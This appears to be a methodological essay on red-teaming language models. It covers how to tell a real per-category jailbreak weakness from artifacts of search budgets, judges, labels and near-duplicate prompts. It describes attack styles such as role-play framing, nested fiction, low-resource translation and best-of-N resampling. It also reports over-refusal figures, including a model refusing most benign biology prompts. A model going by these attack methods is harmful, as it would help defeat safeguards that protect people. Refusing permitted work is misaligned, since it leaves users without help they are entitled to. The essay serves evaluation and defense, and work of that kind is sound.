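According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company builds these tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. This is useful for tracking progress, but it weakens comparisons between categories. If OpenAI collected harder conversations about gore than about hate, a model would score lower on gore even if it were equally good at both. Comparing two models on the same category is more reliable, since both face the same conversations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6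 Sol across all its safety evaluations.

### Safeguards aimed at particular harms

Some of the unevenness in vulnerability is deliberate, because developers work harder to prevent some harms than others. Cybersecurity is the best-documented case. According to OpenAI, the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, though they also hindered harmless users somewhat. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra itself to be more resistant to misuse. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

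The improvement is probably real, but tests like these can exaggerate it. The system card describes a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals) covering biological, violence and cyber risks. Attacking models wrote them to beat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it therefore expects those models to score lower. To check that the new training generalises, the company took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. The set has no prompts on fraud, self-harm or privacy, so a high score doesn't show that a model resists attacks in those categories.

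Strong protection against biological misuse can come with frequent refusals of benign requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) sent prompts about biological research to several models and collected 180 replies from each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 80.6 per cent, while Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused 0.6 per cent. But Opus 4.7 also refused 91.7 per cent of the time when the prompts were benign. A red-teaming profile based only on harmful prompts would show Opus 4.7 as very robust on biology without showing that it refused nearly everything on the subject.

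The benign figure comes from 12 prompts with five replies each. The published interval of 82 to 96 per cent treats these as 60 separate results. If the model refused 11 of the prompts every time and always answered the twelfth, there are effectively only 12 results, and the interval widens to about 65 to 99 per cent. Wording also had a large effect. One alternative framing of the same prompts raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6 to 86.7 per cent.

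Some safeguards allow some requests within a risk category and block others. Anthropic lets Claude Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which helps people defend their own software, but blocks the same work on compiled programs, which attackers do more often. A tester who counted both as harmful would find a high failure rate for cybersecurity, partly because the count would include responses the policy allows.

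The line can also depend on the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, and to apply stricter rules on sexual content and some other subjects to users under 18. One model can therefore have several per-category profiles. OpenAI's published tests also mostly leave out the filters used with the model in its products, so the profile will be different again for an attacker using ChatGPT.

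### Why one type of harm might really be weaker

Even if a difference between harm types persists with enough valid prompts and a decent judge, it could have several causes, and the right response from the developer depends on the cause.

Training is the reason with the most direct evidence. OpenAI compared versions of GPT-5 from August and October 2025 on the same categories. The score for mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926, and the score for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, rose from 0.507 to 0.976. The score for threatening hate rose only from 0.780 to 0.791, and the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. Such a concentrated change almost certainly came from work on those first two problems. OpenAI had chosen conversations that its models handled badly, which partly explains the low August scores but not the later improvement. Developers can fix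 this kind of weakness through training.

The most likely reason for the low scores on erotic content and regulated advice is that the developer allows the model to answer at least some of these requests. A tester can check this by judging the replies against the developer's rules as well as the benchmark's. If replies that fail under the benchmark's rules pass under the developer's, the two sets of rules differ on what counts as harm, and more training would only make the model refuse requests that its developer wants it to answer.

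A harm's severity affects a model's vulnerability mostly through training and policy, because developers work hardest on the harms that worry them most. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, is not very worried by failures on gore and thinks a little more sexual content is probably an improvement. If developers agree, their models will score lower in those categories. The AIR-BENCH Live averages fit this only roughly. Violence and child sexual abuse score near the top and erotic content near the bottom, as expected, but fraud scores well below hate speech, even though fraud is not a minor harm.

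The effect of a request's specificity is harder to separate from the other factors. Almost any fluent answer fulfils a request for a persuasive political message. A request for help with a weapon may need exact technical details, and a model that lacks them will give only a partial answer even if it doesn't refuse. The model would then look more vulnerable in the first category even if it refused equally often in both. Naphade and colleagues' new prompts were more concrete than the 2024 ones and got lower scores, but half of them also opened with an appeal to authority, so the effect of concreteness is unclear. A cleaner test would put equal numbers of vague and specific requests in every category.

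### Which harm types recur as weak

Sexual content between adults is the most common weak category on plain requests. It ranks near the bottom in AIR-BENCH Live and had the highest rate of unsafe responses to plain requests in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. Under attack, its rate in the MLCommons benchmark was no longer unusual, and attacks in the RainbowPlus archive for Ministral-8B succeeded least often in this category. This pattern fits models that are permissive about sexual content rather than easy to trick. Gore looks similar, but the evidence comes only from OpenAI.

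Models do worst on automated decisions and regulated advice in AIR-BENCH Live, by a clear margin. Most of the other tests don't include these categories, so they can't be used to check the result. Judges also disagree so much about advice that the apparent weakness there may come from how the category is defined.

The evidence for a recurring weakness under attack is strongest for cybercrime. Attack success rates for cybercrime were high for the older models in Joo and colleagues' study, malware was GPT-5's relatively weak point, and cybersecurity was the weakest category for Opus 4.8 under one of Franco's two attacks. These results are also changing faster than those for other harm types. Franco found low rates for cybersecurity on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest the same. Some of the newest models have largely lost this weakness, so a developer relying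 on the 2025 results would overestimate their vulnerability.

Privacy is not consistently a weak category. Joo and colleagues found it very weak, but it scored above average in AIR-BENCH Live and was among GPT-5's better categories in August 2025. Hoang and colleagues had only eight prompts on it. Results for fraud and other nonviolent crime also vary. Nonviolent illicit behaviour was one of GPT-5's lower scores in August 2025, at 0.720, but was GPT-5.6 Sol's highest a year later, although on a different version of the test.

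Violence and hate speech are more often strong categories for models than weak ones. Violent crime had the lowest rate of unsafe responses to plain requests in the MLCommons benchmark, and hate had the lowest average failure rate in SSP-Bench. But the exceptions are too large to assume that a new model will be strong in these categories. Grok 4.1 failed on more than a quarter of SSP-Bench's hate prompts, and the MLCommons attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses for violent crime about tenfold.

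## How to tell a general weakness from an effect of the search

Tests with fixed prompts usually find clear differences between harm types, so if an automated search reports nearly the same attack success rate (ASR) in every risk category, that similarity needs explaining. There are five main possible explanations, and each predicts a different result that a tester can check.

| Explanation for an even profile | What a tester should find if it is right |
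|---|---|
| The model is about equally weak everywhere | Successes take a similar number of tries in every category, and the profile stays flat with another attack, judge and list of categories |
| The search spent more tries where attacks were harder | The logs show unequal numbers of tries, and the profile becomes uneven when every category gets the same small budget |
| Near-copies of one prompt fill many cells | Grouping similar prompts leaves only a few distinct attacks, which recur in most categories |
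| Prompts sit under the wrong category | Relabelling moves many prompts and leaves some categories with few successes |
| The judge errs or saturates | Another judge, or a person, gets an uneven profile from the same replies, or most scores sit at one value |

Several of these can be true at once. A search might spend extra tries on self-harm while its judge also flags harmless replies there.

Near-copies of an attack can also point to a real weakness. If one role-play story gets harmful answers about ten kinds of harm, the model has a general problem with that story. But this is one finding repeated ten times, and it is weak evidence of how the model handles other attacks on the same harms.

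Relabelling, rejudging and grouping near-copies need only the saved prompts and replies, so it makes sense to do them first. The other tests need new queries to the target model.

### Equal budgets and tries to the first success

To check whether uneven effort produced the even profile, a tester can rerun the search under these rules:

1. Write the same number of attack goals for every category before the search starts.
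2. Allow each goal the same number of replies from the target model, and switch off any rule that favours weak cells.
3. Run each category separately, so that no category starts with attacks adapted from another.
4. Record every try, including the failures.
5. If a goal succeeds early, leave its remaining tries unused instead of giving them to a harder goal.

The result should be a curve showing the share of goals with at least one success after each number of tries. The next table uses invented figures, with ten goals in each category and a budget of 1,000 tries per goal.

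| Tries per goal | Fraud: goals with a success | Self-harm: goals with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 300 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| **Median tries to first success** | **5** | **300** |

Attacks eventually succeed on 90 per cent of goals in both fraud and self-harm, but a typical fraud goal takes 5 tries and a typical self-harm goal takes 300. The final success rates alone would make the model look equally weak in both categories.

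Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, use curves like these to compare AI agents. They allowed up to ten attack plans per prompt and recorded which plan succeeded first. If none did, they treated the prompt as censored, a statistical term that here means only that the first success lies beyond the ten-plan limit. Dropping these prompts would make a hard category look easier than it is.

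They also reduce each curve to one number, the restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD):

RMJD(S) = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(S)

where D(s) is the share of goals with a success by try s, and S is the budget. Suppose the first successes in the invented table came at tries 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 12 for fraud, and at 40, 90, 150, 220, 300, 300, 420, 600 and 850 for self-harm. With a budget of 1,000, the RMJD is 896 for fraud and 604 for self-harm. With a budget of 100, it is 86 and 7. The number reveals a difference that the final ASR hides, but it still depends on the budget, so it is better to publish the whole curve.

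Their curves use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which can handle goals that received different numbers of tries. It assumes that the reason a goal got fewer tries has nothing to do with how close it was to succeeding. Rainbow Teaming violates this assumption because it gives fewer tries to cells whose prompts already score well. A tester therefore can't fully correct for an uneven search afterwards, even with complete logs.

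Talokar and colleagues compare models and languages, not risk categories. Their tests use 44 base behaviours. If these are spread evenly over the benchmark's 11 harm categories, each category has four, which is too few for a useful curve.

If a tester kept sampling after the first success, the counts alone give the expected number of tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a paper on attacks that draw many samples, uses this formula:

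expected tries to first success = (M + 1) ÷ (k + 1)

where M is the number of stored tries for a goal and k is the number that succeeded. With 599 tries, 119 successes give an expected 5 tries and a single success gives 300. The paper takes the median over goals with at least one success, so a tester who copies this should also report how many goals had none.

The paper warns that tries count as separate attempts only if they differ. If the target always gives the same reply to the same prompt, 500 tries count as one. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of tries. This ratio had medians of 0.97 to 1.00 in the paper's main tests.

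An attack's success rate depends on how its tries are arranged as well as how many it gets. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on the model Vicuna using 50 harmful requests. A rewriting attack succeeded on 64 per cent of requests and DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, on 32 per cent. They then allowed both attacks five replies per request, which cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. Its success rate fell to 16 per cent, while DeepInception's rose to 66 per cent. Each risk category should therefore get the same number of parallel searches and of rounds, as well as the same total number of tries.

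### Plain resampling as a baseline

Some successes need no attack. To find out how many, a tester can send each plain request as many times as the search tried it, with the same model settings and judge. If resampling alone produces the same flat profile, the number of tries explains it and the attack added little. If resampling produces an uneven profile and the attack produces a flat one, the attack helped close the gap, but it may have worked equally well in every category or merely hit a ceiling.

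In the resampling test described earlier, Chouldechova and colleagues used an unusually high temperature. Nguyen and colleagues used the default temperature of a popular program for running models, and sent each of 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times. No request had succeeded with a single reply, but with 100 replies, half had at least one success according to a judge based on the model Qwen3.

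None of their eight attacks on the same model did as well under that judge. The best reached 30 per cent, though the attacks used far fewer replies, from one to 25 per request.

### A judge that had no part in the search

The resampling experiment also shows how a judge alone can make a profile look even. Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 50 per cent with the Qwen3 judge, 80 per cent with a trained classifier, and 100 per cent with a check for refusal phrases. Because the check for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, any division of them into harm types would have given a perfectly even profile. Some of the replies were incoherent text containing words from the request, and an informal reading by hand put the success rate at about 42 per cent.

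The refusal check and the Qwen3 judge disagreed even more on translated attacks. Across three models, requests in languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96 per cent of the time according to the refusal check and 2.7 per cent according to the judge. Of 50 final replies from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English.

So the search needs a separate final judge that neither guided it nor chose which prompts to keep. The tester should run this judge on all saved replies, including those the original judge rejected. The tester should also have people label a sample from each category to get the error rates for the correction formula. Plotting the raw scores helps too, because if nearly all of them are at the maximum, they can no longer show differences between categories.

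Retesting helps when the tester has an archive but no record of the attempts behind it. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack only if all k repeats succeed. A prompt that works 95 per cent of the time has a 77 per cent chance of passing five repeats, while one that works 20 per cent of the time almost never passes. If the fraud prompts pass and the self-harm prompts don't, the self-harm cells probably held lucky successes. Retesting won't reveal a judge's consistent mistakes, so the independent judge should score the repeats too.

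### Relabelling prompts and grouping near-copies

A tester can check the labels by removing them and having a classifier or a person sort every prompt again, including the failed ones, under a second taxonomy. A flat profile that appears under both taxonomies is harder to attribute to broad or overlapping categories.

The choice of category list can greatly change the counts. Hoang and colleagues put 16 of AdvBench's 520 requests under physical harm, while *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) used a list of 17 categories and put 72 there. Its explicit rule for overlaps assigned requests that fit both a specific category and "illegal activities" to the specific one. Hoang and colleagues put 296 requests under illegal activity, so a rule like this could account for much of the difference. They also found similar rates across categories for most models, while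 *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* found stronger resistance in categories involving direct threats to human life. The two studies used different attacks, so the new labels are only one possible reason for the different findings.

To find near-copies, the tester should compare every successful prompt with every other one. Rainbow Teaming's similarity filter does not make all these comparisons. Blanking out the words that name the harm makes a shared template easier to spot.

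Suppose every category has nine successful attacks. In self-harm, all nine use the same role-play story, while in fraud only two do and the other seven are all different. Grouping similar attacks leaves one distinct attack in self-harm and eight in fraud. The tester can then ban the shared story and rerun the search with equal budgets. If the model now resists the self-harm attacks but not the fraud attacks, the story was responsible for the equal counts. If the model still fails about equally often in both categories, a general weakness becomes more likely.

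### What the published results can say

In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, unsafe-response rates under attack differed by at most about eight percentage points between categories, the smallest well-documented spread. Every category got the same number of prompts and the attacks did not adapt to the target's replies, so uneven effort cannot explain this pattern.

The way prompts were selected could also make the categories more alike than they are in real requests. Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 prompts on 12 models and kept those that got unsafe replies from at least two. They ranked these by how many models had answered safely, and reviewers picked 24 from the top 75 in each category. In every category, this process selects prompts that most models refuse but some don't.

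The flat profile is also an average over eight models, so it could look flat even if one model were weak on fraud and another on hate speech. Maple and colleagues withhold each model's results by category because they can't yet give proper margins of error. Their judge's calibration can't settle the matter either, since its 859 labelled replies came from only 15 original prompts, one or two per category.

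Rainbow Teaming offers two more pieces of evidence. Samvelyan and colleagues tried the prompts from four models' finished archives on other models, without a new search. The table gives the share of prompts for which Llama Guard flagged at least one of four replies, averaged over three archives.

| Prompts found against | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
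| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, the prompts kept about half of their success on another model, but the share ranged from 1 to 93 per cent depending on the pair of models. Attacks found against the safer models mostly carried over better than those found against the weaker ones.

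The archives for Llama 2 and Mistral have almost the same success rates, 95 and 96 per cent. But the prompts that work against Mistral hardly ever work against Llama 2, which evidently took much stronger attacks to break. Two categories within one archive could differ in the same way, and you couldn't tell from their success rates.

The transfer results are totals, so they can't show whether a weakness in a particular category is general or an effect of the search. A rate of 50 per cent could mean five successes in every category, or ten in half of the categories and none in the rest. Breaking the rates down by category would take little work and be quite informative, because the receiving model gets the same number of prompts in each category, each prompt is tried four times, and no search adapts to that model. The prompts would still vary in strength, because the original search was more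 intensive in some cells than in others.

In the other experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues generated 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the attacks in 12 of them, and tested it on the 300 prompts in the remaining three. As judged by GPT-4, the ASR on these prompts fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent. A new search against the trained model then succeeded in 39 per cent of cells.

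The gap between 0.3 and 39 per cent shows that the held-out prompts were a poor guide to how the model would handle new attacks. Those prompts came from the same search, mutator and grid as the training data. Once the search could adapt to the trained model, it found other attacks that worked.

This also doesn't settle whether the original weakness was general. The training covered all ten categories, so it could have fixed one common fault or ten separate ones. The 39 successes might be spread evenly, with about four per category, or they might fill three categories completely, with nine more in a fourth.

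A better experiment would train the model to refuse attacks from five categories and run equal-budget searches on the other five. If the attack success rate fell about as much in the untrained categories as in the trained ones, the categories would probably share a weakness. The tester would also have to check that the model still answers harmless requests, because a model that had learned to refuse almost everything would show the same drop.

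### When every category has a low success rate

A profile that is flat near zero may mean that the model is robust or that the search was weak. Talokar and colleagues measured how much of a harmful task an agent carried out, on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16.0 with plain one-message requests. It scored 2.2 under X-Teaming, an attack designed for chatbots, and 28.0 under their own attack, which had the same limit of five plans. A tester who had run only X-Teaming would have concluded that the agent was very safe, even though it carried out more of the task when given plain requests.

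Plain requests are therefore a useful minimum. If an attack does worse than no attack, its result says nothing good about the model.

The other tests apply here with small changes. The tester should check that the prompts still ask for something harmful, since a mutator can weaken a request until any reply is safe. Near-copies of a failed prompt add little evidence of robustness. The tester should also try the judge on replies that people have already labelled harmful, and check the scores for artificial ceilings, such as the exact 0.50 at which every search on GPT-5-Mini stopped. If the curve of first successes is still rising when the budget runs out, the low rate is due more to the budget than to the model.

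A positive control would help whether the profile is low or high. The tester could train a copy of the model to help with fraud but no other risk category, then run the whole procedure on it. A sound procedure should produce a high rate for fraud and low rates for the other categories. If the profile is flat, the procedure is failing to detect known differences.

If n independent attempts in a category all fail, the true success rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95 per cent confidence. After 100 failed attempts, the rate could still be 3 per cent, and at that rate an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

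### Predicting success at larger budgets

Testers often can't afford thousands of tries per goal. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the results of large budgets from small ones. They assume that each goal has its own fixed chance of success per try and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. For large numbers of tries, this leads to

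ASR after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n tries) × (n ÷ N)^α

where n is the number of tries the tester made, N is the larger number of interest, and ASR is the share of goals with at least one success. The tester estimates α from how the successes are distributed over the goals. A larger α means that the remaining goals give way faster. (A sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

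Suppose two categories both have an ASR of 60 per cent after 100 tries, with an α of 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other. After 1,000 tries, the formula predicts 75 per cent for the first and 90 per cent for the second. Two categories given the same number of tries can therefore look equal at one budget and differ at another. Feng and colleagues found a similar effect when comparing attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, where random changes to letters did worse than a trained attacker on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth.

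In a test on 159 harmful requests, the method used 100 tries per request to predict the ASR after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Treating each request's observed success rate as exact gave an error of 12.04 points, largely because this assumes that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed.

The errors grew when requests had uneven budgets and when there were fewer requests, reaching 2.9 points with 40 requests. Feng and colleagues fitted the whole set together. A single risk category with ten goals would give a much rougher estimate of α, so small differences between the predicted curves of two categories would be weak evidence that the categories differ.

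*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law like the formula above, and attributes part of the pattern in earlier studies to their small datasets. Predicting success at 1,000 tries from results at 100 seems reasonable given the measured errors, but I would be much more cautious about predicting success at a million.

### Estimating the failures nobody has found

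A curve of first successes shows how quickly attacks on known goals work, but not how many other kinds of failure exist. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species remain unseen. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as species discovery and applies their methods to it.

The basic idea is that rare finds carry information about missing ones. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably more to come. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes several estimators built on these single sightings, called singletons. The simplest is the Good–Turing estimate:

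chance that the next find is a new species ≈ singletons ÷ all finds

In red-teaming, a find would be a successful attack and a species would be a distinct type of failure, such as helping with one particular kind of fraud. Suppose a tester has 100 successes in fraud and ten in self-harm. If four types of fraud failure have occurred only once, the chance that the next success in fraud is a new type is about 4 per cent. If six types of self-harm failure have occurred only once, the chance for self-harm is about 60 per cent. Both categories count as covered, but most of self-harm is still unexplored.

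The Chao estimator gives a rough minimum for the number of unseen types by dividing the square of the number seen exactly once by twice the number seen exactly twice. If fraud has four types seen once and four seen twice, the estimate is 16 ÷ 8 = 2 unseen types. If self-harm has six seen once and two seen twice, the estimate is 36 ÷ 4 = 9.

The Good–Toulmin estimator predicts how many new types a second sample of the same size would contain. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) illustrates it with the naturalist Corbet, who caught 118 butterfly species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. Alternately adding and subtracting these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …) gives about 75 new species for another two years of trapping.

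The estimate assumes independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which an adaptive search does not provide. A search that builds on its successes will keep finding the same types of failure, while one that seeks empty cells will find many types only once. Either way, the estimate reflects the search at least as much as the model. Sampling many prompts from a fixed attacker, with no feedback, would come much closer to meeting the assumption, but the estimate would still cover only the failures that this attacker could find.

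A tester should group near-copies but record the number in each group, because deleting the copies would turn every type into a singleton. An archive that keeps one prompt per cell doesn't preserve these counts. False alarms can also distort the counts, since each one can look like a new and rare type of failure.

It is not yet clear how quickly new types of language model failure run out. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), which covers model errors in general rather than attacks, proposes that the number of recurring types grows only logarithmically with the number of failures examined. Going from 100 failures to 1,000 would then add about as many types as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The paper notes that existing error catalogues report only final totals, so the proposal still needs to be tested directly by counting types in samples of increasing size. Red-teamers who log every successful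 attack could run that test separately for each risk category.
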